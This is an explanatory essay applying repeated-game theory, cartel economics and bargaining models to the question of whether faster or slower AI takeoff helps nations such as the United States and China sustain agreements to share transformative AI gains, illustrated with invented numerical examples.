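# Takeoff speed and the sharing of transformative AI gains between nations

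## What nations would share, and what takeoff speed means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A few countries, mainly the United States and China, host the companies most likely to build it, and much of the resulting wealth and power could stay with them. Benefit-sharing is an arrangement in which the countries that lead in AI give others some of the gains as money, access, technology or control. No higher authority could make a leading country keep such a promise, so the agreement lasts only while that country is better off keeping it than breaking it. Whether it is better off may depend on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

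### Transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from a charitable funder deciding where to spend its money. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added more concrete tests. AI would very likely qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it could replace human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons caused the transition.

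*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and notes that no such transformation has happened yet. Karnofsky's looser definition suits the subject of sharing better, because a country could gain an enormous advantage from AI that excels only at weapons design or drug discovery, long before machines replaced all human workers.

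### Takeoff speed, timelines, leads and absorption

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, measured takeoff speed by the time between the first AI of near human level and AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all areas. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. They preferred a slow takeoff, mainly because it would leave more time for safety work. They also expected a slow takeoff to leave several developers with advanced AI, since competitors would have time to catch up.

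A report on takeoff from Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky wrote for, instead focuses on the period before human-level AI, when systems fall short of human ability but already have a huge impact. The period after human-level AI matters more for a sharing agreement, because a leading country might then stop needing partners.

People easily confuse takeoff speed with three other quantities. One is timelines, the date when human-level AI arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a teaching text from the French Centre for AI Safety, uses "timelines" for when transformative AI comes and "takeoff" for what happens afterwards. Forecasters also estimate the two separately. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the expected date of fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, and gave its takeoff forecast as a separate result.

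Another is the size of the lead, which is the gap in AI capability between the country ahead (the leader) and the country behind (the follower). *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a mathematical model of technology races, treats this gap as a separate variable. In the model, when the rewards for coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap falls within a middle range.

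Another kind of speed is absorption, or how fast the economy puts AI to work. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls the rise in AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the rise in its effect on the world "impact takeoff", which can lag well behind. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report the economist Ben Jones's finding that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. The lag also differs between countries. An essay from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that poorer countries adopt AI later, so the income gap between them and the richest economies widens for a time even while AI raises growth in both.

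An invented example shows that each quantity can change while the others stay put. Each row below the first changes one number.

| Case | Human-level AI arrives | Takeoff lasts | Leader is ahead by | Economy absorbs AI over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2030 | 2 years | 6 months | 10 years |
| Later timeline | 2040 | 2 years | 6 months | 10 years |
| Faster takeoff | 2030 | 2 months | 6 months | 10 years |
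| Larger lead | 2030 | 2 years | 18 months | 10 years |
| Slower absorption | 2030 | 2 years | 6 months | 25 years |

In practice, the numbers would probably move together somewhat. A very fast takeoff might well speed up absorption, since better AI could help with its own adoption. But a claim about one number doesn't by itself settle the others. In the "faster takeoff" row, the leader has gone far past human level before the follower reaches it, although the lead is the same six months as in the starting case.

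### What a country can share, and why it would

The fullest list of options is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper sorts the options by stage of production into the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn.

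Money is the most flexible thing to share, because a recipient can spend it on anything. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or pay into a global fund. Companies could sign a Windfall Clause, a promise to donate part of any profits above some very high threshold. A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, so that payments grow with the industry.

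Access means letting people abroad use the models, whether through ordinary applications, through an interface that other software can call, or by publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Access also depends on price. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, and Dennis and colleagues put the cost of a year's subscription at no less than a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries.

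Compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) is the easiest resource to share in measured amounts, as chips or as time on cloud servers. Knowledge covers training methods, data and the skills of engineers. These inputs depend on each other. Chips do little for a country without people who can use them, and about a third of the world's population still lacks reliable internet access.

Giving other nations a say in control goes further than any of these. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which takes the US government's perspective, lists "seats at the table" that Washington could offer. These range from letting other nations add tests to the evaluation of American models to giving them decision rights over whether and how to use the most advanced systems.

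The options also differ in how easily the giver can take them back, which matters a great deal for whether an agreement survives. A leader can cut off cloud computing or model access in an afternoon, so it can punish a partner who cheats, but this also gives the partner good reason to worry. The recipient keeps published weights and engineering knowledge whatever happens, so the leader can't threaten to withdraw them.

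Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for sharing. Inclusive growth is the wish to bring AI's economic benefits to poorer countries and to workers whose jobs AI takes over. Technological self-determination is the wish for countries to be able to develop, adopt and regulate AI according to their own values and needs, without undue outside control. In geopolitical bargaining, a leading state offers to share in return for concessions, such as other countries adopting safety standards, supporting its export controls or staying out of a race they would otherwise feel obliged to run.

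The motives can conflict. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that what a leading state calls sharing may amount to dependency for the recipient. They point to sharing's poor record in global health, where developing countries provide genetic samples for research but usually fail to get the resulting pandemic products in exchange. Generosity has not been a very dependable motive either. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Bargaining looks like a more reliable basis for a lasting agreement, because the leading state gets something in return and would lose it if it stopped sharing.

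### Shallow and deep sharing

Agreements also differ in their depth of sharing, which is the fraction of the gains, or of control over the technology, that they commit their parties to share. Foreign aid and discounted subscriptions are shallow. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI, which is too little for any government to go to much trouble to protect or escape.

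*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a deep form of sharing, in which the United States and China would agree on a fixed division of all future resources before either knew which of them would come out ahead. An even split would have a depth of one half.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. The distinction is blurry, according to the essay, since a large enough payment that the giver cannot revoke is itself a transfer of power. Its main example, in which the United States wants China to stop developing its most advanced AI, shows why shallow sharing may not be enough. China would be giving up its best protection against a broken promise, so cash or model access that the United States could later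 withdraw would be weak compensation.

### Agreements without an enforcer

Great powers, unlike companies, have no court that can force them to keep an agreement. Forethought doubts that reputational damage and one-off sanctions would stop a country from breaking a deal when doing so was attractive. If the deal broke down, a recipient that had planned around the promised benefits could end up worse off than if it had never received any. The parties therefore need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each keeps because doing so is in its own interest. Stafford and Trager study such a pact, in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange.

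Game theory has a standard way to work out when such a pact holds. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to share gains and to limit a risky line of AI development. Each year, each country either keeps the agreement or breaks it, say by withholding payments or running a secret project. The table gives each country's gain for the year in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
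| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If the countries meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, getting 7 instead of 4 if B keeps it and 2 instead of 0 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had kept it.

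The result can change in a repeated game, where the countries meet year after year. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) uses such a game to study a different problem between nations, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In its model, any nation can violate the agreement at any time, but a violation ends it permanently and every nation goes back to acting alone. A country considering a violation must therefore weigh one good year against all the worse years that follow.

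Three quantities settle the matter:

- The *sharing surplus* is what a country gains per period from the agreement compared with having none. Here it is 4 − 2 = 2.
- The *temptation* is the one-off gain from breaking the agreement while the other side still keeps it. Here it is 7 − 4 = 3.
- The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a government puts on a gain one year later, including the chance that the agreement has ended by then.

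A country that keeps the agreement forever gets 4 + 4δ + 4δ² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − δ). A country that breaks it gets 7 once and 2 in every later year, for a total of 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. That number is the cooperation threshold, the lowest discount factor at which keeping the agreement pays at least as well as breaking it. With δ at 0.8, keeping it brings 20 and breaking it 15. With δ at 0.5 the totals are 8 and 9, and the agreement collapses.

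For any game of this form the threshold has a short formula:

threshold = temptation / (temptation + sharing surplus).

A low threshold means that even fairly impatient governments would cooperate. One of the test games in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) has a seller who earns 3 a round by selling good products, can earn 4 once by passing off a bad one, and earns nothing after that. The temptation is 1 and the surplus is 3, so the threshold is one quarter. The formula also shows that deeper sharing is harder to sustain only if the temptation grows faster than the surplus. If an agreement twice as deep doubled every number in the table, the threshold would still be 0.6.

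The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and how likely it thinks the agreement is to last. Suppose a government weights next year's gains at 0.95 and sees a one-in-ten chance that the agreement will have ended by then. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and it cooperates. If it sees a one-in-two chance instead, its discount factor drops to about 0.48 and it cheats, even though it cares about the future as much as before.

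The table depends on two of Forethought's conditions for this kind of cooperation: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, and no single breach is decisive. A country that cheats unseen, or becomes too strong to punish by cheating, escapes the two-unit years meant to deter it.

Takeoff speed could affect every part of this calculation, and the two sides of the debate start from different parts. One side argues that a fast takeoff helps cooperation because large returns would come soon, making continued cooperation worth more than cheating, while a slow takeoff leaves a long period in which nations gain more by cheating. The other side argues that a fast takeoff hurts cooperation because it shifts power too quickly for nations to keep their promises and leaves too little time to detect and respond to a secret advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models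 this time limit as a shrinking window for response.

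## The case that a faster takeoff makes deep sharing easier

The argument that a fast takeoff helps sharing depends on how soon the large gains arrive. If they are only a few years away, a government now in office would care about losing them and might keep to a deeper sharing agreement than it otherwise would.

The argument applies the theory of repeated games to AI, and researchers on AI agreements do not seem to have made it in print. The closest proposal, Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), does not base its reasoning on takeoff speed. It calls for the two countries to pool the talent and knowledge of two leading companies in one laboratory, and to split the computing power for running its models roughly equally. Once one country has a model, a copy for the other costs almost nothing, and both can have the science and growth that they would forgo under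 a ban. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), an essay by the same two writers from seven weeks earlier, treats takeoff as a reason for a country that is already ahead to race harder, because each further step ahead would be worth more than the one before.

### A takeoff in the repeated game

The basic cooperation threshold, temptation / (temptation + sharing surplus), assumes that payoffs never change. The following illustration uses invented numbers to add a takeoff to the standard repeated game.

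Two countries begin sharing when AI reaches roughly human level, and each gains a surplus of s a year. Takeoff is complete after T years (T is small if takeoff is fast), and the surplus then jumps to G times s and stays there. A country that cheats now makes a one-time gain of d, the temptation, but its breach ends all sharing.

By cheating, the country loses s in every later year, plus an extra (G − 1)s in every year from year T onwards. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth s[δ + (G − 1)δᵀ]/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the agreement therefore pays at least as well as breaking it when

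d/s ≤ [δ + (G − 1)δᵀ]/(1 − δ).

The left side is the temptation, measured in years of today's surplus, and the right side is the largest temptation the agreement can withstand. If G is 1, there is no takeoff and the condition reduces to the basic threshold. A larger G adds the term (G − 1)δᵀ, which shrinks as T grows because δ is less than 1.

Suppose takeoff multiplies the surplus by ten, and cheating now is worth 20 years of today's surplus. The countries then need the following discount factors to start and keep sharing.

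| Takeoff is complete after | Cooperation threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.81 |
| 20 years | 0.90 |
| 50 years | 0.94 |
| No takeoff | 0.95 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.85 would keep the agreement if takeoff took five years and break it if takeoff took twenty.

The agreement is weakest in its first year, when the large gains are furthest away, and grows stronger as they approach. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can hold once those gains are 19 years away or less. Nations therefore do better by cheating during the first 11 years of a 30-year takeoff and the first 31 years of a 50-year one, but at no point in a ten-year takeoff.

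Assuming a sudden jump in year T makes slow takeoffs look worse than they probably would be, since a slow takeoff would deliver some of its gains before year T. Suppose the surplus instead grows by a steady percentage each year until it reaches ten times its starting level. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement can withstand a temptation of 53 years' surplus if takeoff lasts ten years (compared with 40 under a sudden jump), 24 if it lasts thirty (compared with 13) and 16 if it lasts fifty (compared with 9). A faster takeoff still helps, but a temptation of 20 years' surplus no longer breaks the agreement in a 30-year takeoff.

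### Deeper agreements

Takeoff speed also affects how much the countries can share. Deeper sharing is harder to sustain if it increases the temptation to cheat faster than it increases the surplus, and there is some reason to expect that it would. Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a country whose AI is 5 percent better than its rival's captures an extra 5 percent of world output, while one whose AI is 10 percent better captures an extra 20 percent, so doubling the lead quadruples the gain. A country that shares deeply hands over more of its knowledge and perhaps gives up more of its own projects, so a partner who cheats could open up a larger lead.

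Let x be the depth of sharing, from 0 for none to 1 for everything. Suppose the yearly surplus is x and the temptation is 20x², so doubling the depth doubles the surplus but quadruples the temptation. The temptation then equals 20x years of surplus. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no takeoff, the agreement holds only if the temptation is at most 9 years of surplus, so the deepest sustainable x is 9/20, or 0.45. If a tenfold takeoff takes 30 years, the limit rises to 12.8 years and the deepest sustainable x to 0.64. If it takes ten years, the limit is 40 years and the countries can share everything.

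These depths depend heavily on how much a country gains by cheating. If that gain were three times as large, the depths would be 0.15 with no takeoff, 0.21 with a 30-year takeoff and 0.67 with a ten-year one. The fast takeoff would still allow the deepest agreement, but the countries could no longer share everything.

### What cartels do when demand rises

The theory behind these calculations comes from economics, where it has mainly been used to explain how firms keep prices high without an enforceable contract. Economists call the general result the folk theorem: players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) cites a 1971 paper by James Friedman for the version in which all players can see what the others have done.

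High returns do not always help a cartel. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models firms that observe each period's demand before they set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The punishment is the loss of future cartel profits, which depend on average demand in the years to come. A boom today does not raise that average, so it increases the temptation to undercut without increasing the punishment.

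In an invented example, two firms each earn 10 in a slump and 30 in a boom if they hold the cartel price, and slumps and booms are equally likely each year. A firm that undercuts takes its rival's profit as well, so cheating gains it an extra 10 in a slump or 30 in a boom. At a discount factor of 0.55, losing the cartel costs at most about 24, so the firms can't hold the full price in a boom. The best they can do is cut it until each earns about 16. Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for this pattern in American industry. Price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s came when demand was high, and cement prices tended to fall in booms and rise in slumps.

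In their model, each year's demand is independent of the last. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms foresee how demand will change. A firm still gains most from cheating at the height of a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because they then have little future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are higher when demand is rising than when it is falling.

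The years before a fast takeoff resemble a period of rising demand, because returns are modest now and will soon be much larger. Haltiwanger and Harrington's result favours cooperation in such periods. The year in which the gains arrive looks more like Rotemberg and Saloner's boom, and whether sharing survives it depends on what comes afterwards. A cheater still has much to lose if AI keeps producing large gains that the countries need each other to enjoy. That deterrent is weaker if takeoff is more like a single scramble for territory or patents, where most of the gains are available at once.

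The outcome also depends on what the countries would earn without an agreement. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* finds that limits on how much firms can produce may reverse Haltiwanger and Harrington's result. With such limits, firms still make profits after a cartel collapses, and those profits rise with demand. A firm that cheats may therefore lose less from the collapse when demand is rising, even though the cartel itself is earning more.

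The same could happen with AI. Suppose a country gets 4 a year with an agreement and 2 without one, and takeoff raises the first figure to 40. If takeoff also raises the second figure to 20, the country's surplus from the agreement grows from 2 to 20, so G is 10. If it raises the second figure to 38, the surplus is still 2, G is 1, and the approach of takeoff does nothing to hold the agreement together. Sharing depends on how much of the gain from AI a country would lose by falling out with its partner, which could be a small part of a very large total.

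### Whether sharing would outlast takeoff

The calculation so far assumes that the countries will keep sharing after takeoff. But they will face a new temptation then, and there will still be nobody to enforce the agreement. Since the surplus no longer grows, the basic condition applies: the post-takeoff temptation divided by the post-takeoff surplus must be at most δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the surplus has risen from 1 to 10. A country that forfeits all future surplus then loses 90 in present value. If the temptation has reached 40, or four years' surplus, it is still below 90, and both countries keep sharing. They can therefore count on the later gains from the start, and the thresholds in the table above hold for every takeoff of five years or more.

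If the temptation has instead reached 200, or 20 years' surplus, each country will cheat as soon as takeoff is complete. Both can foresee this, so in the year before, neither has any future sharing to lose, and both cheat then instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. The prospect of a tenfold surplus doesn't help sustain the agreement, because neither country expects to share it. To keep the agreement from collapsing, the countries need a discount factor of 0.95 whether takeoff takes one year or fifty, the same as they would need with no takeoff at all.

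A faster takeoff therefore helps only if it raises the sharing surplus by more than it raises the temptation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. The paper argues that once superintelligence exists, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power. A winner who needs nothing from anyone gains no surplus from sharing, so sharing would not be worthwhile however patient the winner was. A fast takeoff may produce such a winner if it shifts power abruptly. But the ratio of temptation to surplus could stay low if neither country gained a large lead. In a joint laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib propose, both countries would already have the current model and the computers to run it, so a cheater could deny its partner only the next improvement.

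Countries could also do what Rotemberg and Saloner's cartels do and cooperate less closely when the temptation is greatest, rather than let the agreement collapse. Suppose takeoff multiplies both the surplus and the temptation by ten, to 10x and 200x². At a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement whose depth is fixed can then share at most 0.45, however fast takeoff is. But if the countries plan to reduce the depth to 0.45 after a ten-year takeoff, they can share everything until then. A country that cheated in the first year would gain 20 but lose about 21, because even at the reduced depth, sharing is worth much more after takeoff.

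If nobody knows when takeoff will come, the countries can't reason backward from a known last year. Sharing can then survive until takeoff even if everyone expects it to end there, but in that case a nearer takeoff makes sharing harder to sustain, not easier. Suppose the early temptation is only four years' surplus and the government's discount factor would be 0.9 if takeoff never came. If takeoff has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the agreement can withstand a temptation of 5.9 years' surplus, so it survives. If the chance is 20 percent, it can withstand only 2.6 years' surplus, so it fails.

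### Models in which a nearer breakthrough hurts

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches this reversed conclusion. In its model, two countries choose each round between a cautious and an accelerated programme. They collect small returns from ordinary progress until one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game. The country that gets there first receives a larger prize, and both suffer a loss if either has accelerated. The report concludes that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

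To see why, suppose the first country to reach AGI receives 100 and the second receives 20 (all numbers here are invented). Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, but acceleration by either country reduces what each receives by 5 when AGI arrives. Until then, each country earns 4 a round if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. Once either country accelerates, the two never cooperate again.

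If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, continued caution is worth 96 to each country and breaking away about 79. If the chance is 50 percent, caution is worth 64 and breaking away 67.5, so cooperation fails. This happens because the countries have fewer rounds of ordinary returns to protect and the race for the prize is more likely to be settled immediately.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI ends the relationship with an unequal payout, whereas in the timing argument it begins the most valuable years of the relationship. If the two countries in the example could guarantee each other an equal split of 60 each, caution would still be worth 64 at the higher chance of AGI, but breaking away would be worth only 59.5, so cooperation would hold again. The RAND model also concerns when AGI arrives more than how fast it improves afterwards, so it is relevant to takeoff speed only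 if the arrival of AGI settles the contest.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives little reason to think that repetition alone will produce cooperation. It starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. The competition gets worse when Root adds repeated play, powerful new weapons or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

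Shared danger is also central to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two competing AI firms. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can agree to pace themselves by moving no faster than safety research, and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. If the disaster risk is not too high, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms do better by pacing than by racing.

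Larger returns make it harder to persuade firms to hold back. Suppose the disaster risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. Firms would then hold back only if the yearly rate of disaster were at least half the rate at which profits would grow in a race. If AI progress became twice as profitable, the danger needed to persuade them would also double.

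This is compatible with the timing argument, in which larger returns help cooperation, because the two concern different kinds of agreement. Firms that pace themselves give up more when the returns from going faster are higher. Countries that share the gains from a takeoff still receive them, so higher returns give them more to lose by falling out. Both effects would apply to an agreement that paid China to stop developing its most advanced AI. China would have a reason to stay in if it expected a large payment, but also a reason to leave if it expected its own takeoff to be equally profitable. *Agreements Have a Clock* models restraint, but it allows that a growing gain from cooperation could offset a shrinking window for response.

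### One year, three years or ten

For a patient government deciding whether to keep a sharing agreement, the prospect of a takeoff within the decade matters far more than its exact length, so the few years over which forecasters often disagree make little difference. With an annual discount factor of 0.95 and a tenfold takeoff, the agreement can withstand a temptation to break it worth 190 years of today's surplus if takeoff is complete in one year, 173 if it takes three years, and 127 if it takes ten. With no takeoff, the figure is 19.

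The gap narrows further if the economy takes time to absorb the technology, because T runs until the gains arrive. If absorption adds ten years, the gains arrive in year 11 with a one-year takeoff and in year 13 with a three-year takeoff, and the agreement can withstand 121 and 111 respectively.

Speed matters more to a government with a short horizon, such as one that expects to lose the next election or doubts that its partner will stay in the agreement. If its discount factor is 0.7, the agreement holds as long as cheating gains it no more than 23 years' surplus when takeoff takes one year, 13 when it takes three and 3 when it takes ten. If cheating gains it 20 years' surplus, the agreement holds only with the one-year takeoff.

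This government would also find it hard to keep sharing after takeoff. At a discount factor of 0.7, it would do so only if the temptation to cheat at that point were worth at most 2.3 years of the new surplus. Even the favourable case above, with a later temptation worth four years' surplus, requires a discount factor of at least 0.8. Given an early temptation of 20 and a tenfold takeoff, speed affects whether a government shares only if its discount factor is between 0.8 and about 0.95. Less patient governments cheat however fast takeoff is, and more patient ones share even if no takeoff is coming.

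### Behaviour in laboratory games

People playing repeated games for money respond to the cooperation threshold, though less reliably than the theory assumes. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies in which pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew, and this probability served as the discount factor. Participants played many such games, usually with different partners.

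By their seventh game, 14 percent of players opened by cooperating when the discount factor was below the threshold, compared with 49 percent when it was at or above the threshold. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 17 and 53 percent. A discount factor at or above the threshold makes cooperation much more common, but about half the players still refuse to risk it.

The gap depends heavily on experience. In the first game it was only 17 points, 34 percent against 51. In one game, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent was estimated to raise cooperation from 49 to 62 percent among beginners, and from 20 to 81 percent by the fifteenth game. The United States and China may get only one attempt at sharing transformative AI, so the beginners, who paid fairly little attention to the future, are perhaps the better guide.

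The threshold ignores what a player loses by cooperating with someone who cheats, which is one reason for caution. A stricter test adds this loss to the temptation to cheat. It gives the discount factor at which cooperation is worth trying with a partner who is equally likely to cheat from the start or to cooperate until cheated. In the earlier game between countries A and B, a country that is cheated gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by cheating too, and this loss raises the threshold from 0.6 to 5/7, or about 0.71. In the experiments, 63 percent of players cooperated in the fifteenth game when the discount factor passed this stricter test, and 20 percent when it did not. Passing the test did not guarantee that most players would cooperate, and cooperation was highest where the discount factor was well above the stricter threshold.

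Nations would have reason to want such a margin, and a fast takeoff can provide one. Suppose a cheated country loses as much as its partner gains by cheating, again 20 years' surplus. The threshold is then 0.98 with no takeoff, 0.93 if a tenfold takeoff takes twenty years and 0.87 if it takes five. The experiments used the same payoffs in every round, however, so they test how people respond to the threshold but not how they would respond to returns that are about to rise.

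They also suggest how people punish cheats. Three strategies account for most play: always cheating, cooperating until the first betrayal and never again, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat players forgive a partner who returns to cooperation. Governments might do the same, since both sides would lose by refusing to cooperate as the large gains drew near.

Forgiving a breach weakens an agreement much more when takeoff is slow. Suppose a breach suspends sharing for six years instead of ending it, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tenfold takeoff. If takeoff is complete in two years, the suspension covers several of the years with the largest gains, and the cheater loses 34 years' worth of today's surplus. If takeoff takes ten years, sharing resumes before the large gains arrive, and the cheater loses only about 4 years' worth.

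## The case for a bargain before anyone knows who will win

A sharing agreement can also serve as insurance. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will come out ahead, each may prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a gamble on all of them. Once one country has clearly won, it no longer needs the insurance. Insurance is therefore a reason for countries to sign an agreement, and to do it early. The repeated-game argument explains why they might then keep it.

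### A certain share against a gamble

Forethought, a research group, illustrates the argument with two powers that each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can dominate all others and no longer needs their cooperation. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000 units for certain.

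The gamble also pays about 5,000 units on average, so the deal is better only for a government that dislikes risk. Forethought assumes that both governments care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithm has this property. With utility equal to log₁₀ of resources, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, and the expected utility of the gamble is

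½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units (10²) has the same utility as the gamble. Each government would therefore prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the gamble, and the even split gives each of them 5,000.

An even split can suit both countries when one is much more likely to win. If the United States wins with probability p, its expected utility from the gamble is 4p. An even split has a utility of log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, so the United States accepts it as long as its chance of winning is no more than about 92 percent. By the same reasoning, China accepts it as long as the American chance is at least about 8 percent.

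Countries can also agree to shares that match their chances of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a country would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. In the units above, the guarantee is 2,000 and the gamble is worth about 6. A rival with an 80 percent chance of winning also gains, because it would get 8,000 units instead of a gamble worth 1,585.

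Forethought compares this situation to the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know what position they will hold in it. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people behind the veil who maximise expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. John Rawls argued in 1971 that people behind the veil would instead protect whoever ended up worst off. With equal weights, both rules lead to the even split here. Real governments are less ignorant, since they know which country they lead and have some idea who is ahead. Once the winner is known, the terms of a deal depend on what each side could get without one.

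A bargain made in advance works as insurance only if the winner later honours it. A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the essay, objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals.

### How much governments dislike risk, and whether they agree on the odds

This result depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. A government that wants as many units as possible values the even gamble at 5,000.5 and has no reason to prefer a guaranteed 5,000. With a milder dislike of risk, in which utility is the square root of resources, the gamble is worth 2,550. Both countries then prefer the even split only if each has between about a 30 and 70 percent chance of winning.

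A country that lost the race could also lose its independence, and few governments would accept even odds of that. Some leaders may well be close to indifferent to risk, and a government that wants its own system to prevail everywhere might consider half the world far worse than all of it. But even a government indifferent to risk would want a deal if racing were dangerous in itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an arms race could push states to automate nuclear decisions and could end with humanity losing control of AI. If a race had a 10 percent chance of leaving both countries with 1 unit, and a deal removed that chance, the gamble would be worth about 4,500 units to a risk-neutral government, and the even split would again be better.

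Forethought also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but a deal may still be possible when both are quite overconfident. If each side thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, and 10,000 units are enough to satisfy both. If each puts its chance at 95 percent, each demands at least 6,310 and no deal is possible. With square-root utility, however, deals become impossible once each side puts its chance above about 70 percent.

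Such overconfidence is plausible in a secretive race. Fearon (1995), writing about the causes of war, argued that states have private information about their capabilities and a reason to misrepresent it. A country could demand better terms by exaggerating its AI lead, so its rival would have little reason to believe its claims even when they were true.

Different beliefs can occasionally make a bargain easier to reach. In a comment on the essay's summary on an online forum (Forethought and finm, 2026), OscarD suggested that the two countries build one superintelligence together and train it on both Western and Chinese moral texts. Each side presumably believes its own values are right, so each would expect the system to adopt them. Both could then value the deal more highly than an outsider would.

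### Why waiting shrinks the gain

The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the value of its gamble. (The sharing surplus in a repeated game is a yearly flow, whereas this is a single total.) With logarithmic utility it is

10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
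| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

As the United States becomes more likely to win, the surplus from a deal falls slowly at first and then very fast. At a 99 percent chance of winning, a deal is still possible, but the United States would insist on at least 91 percent of everything.

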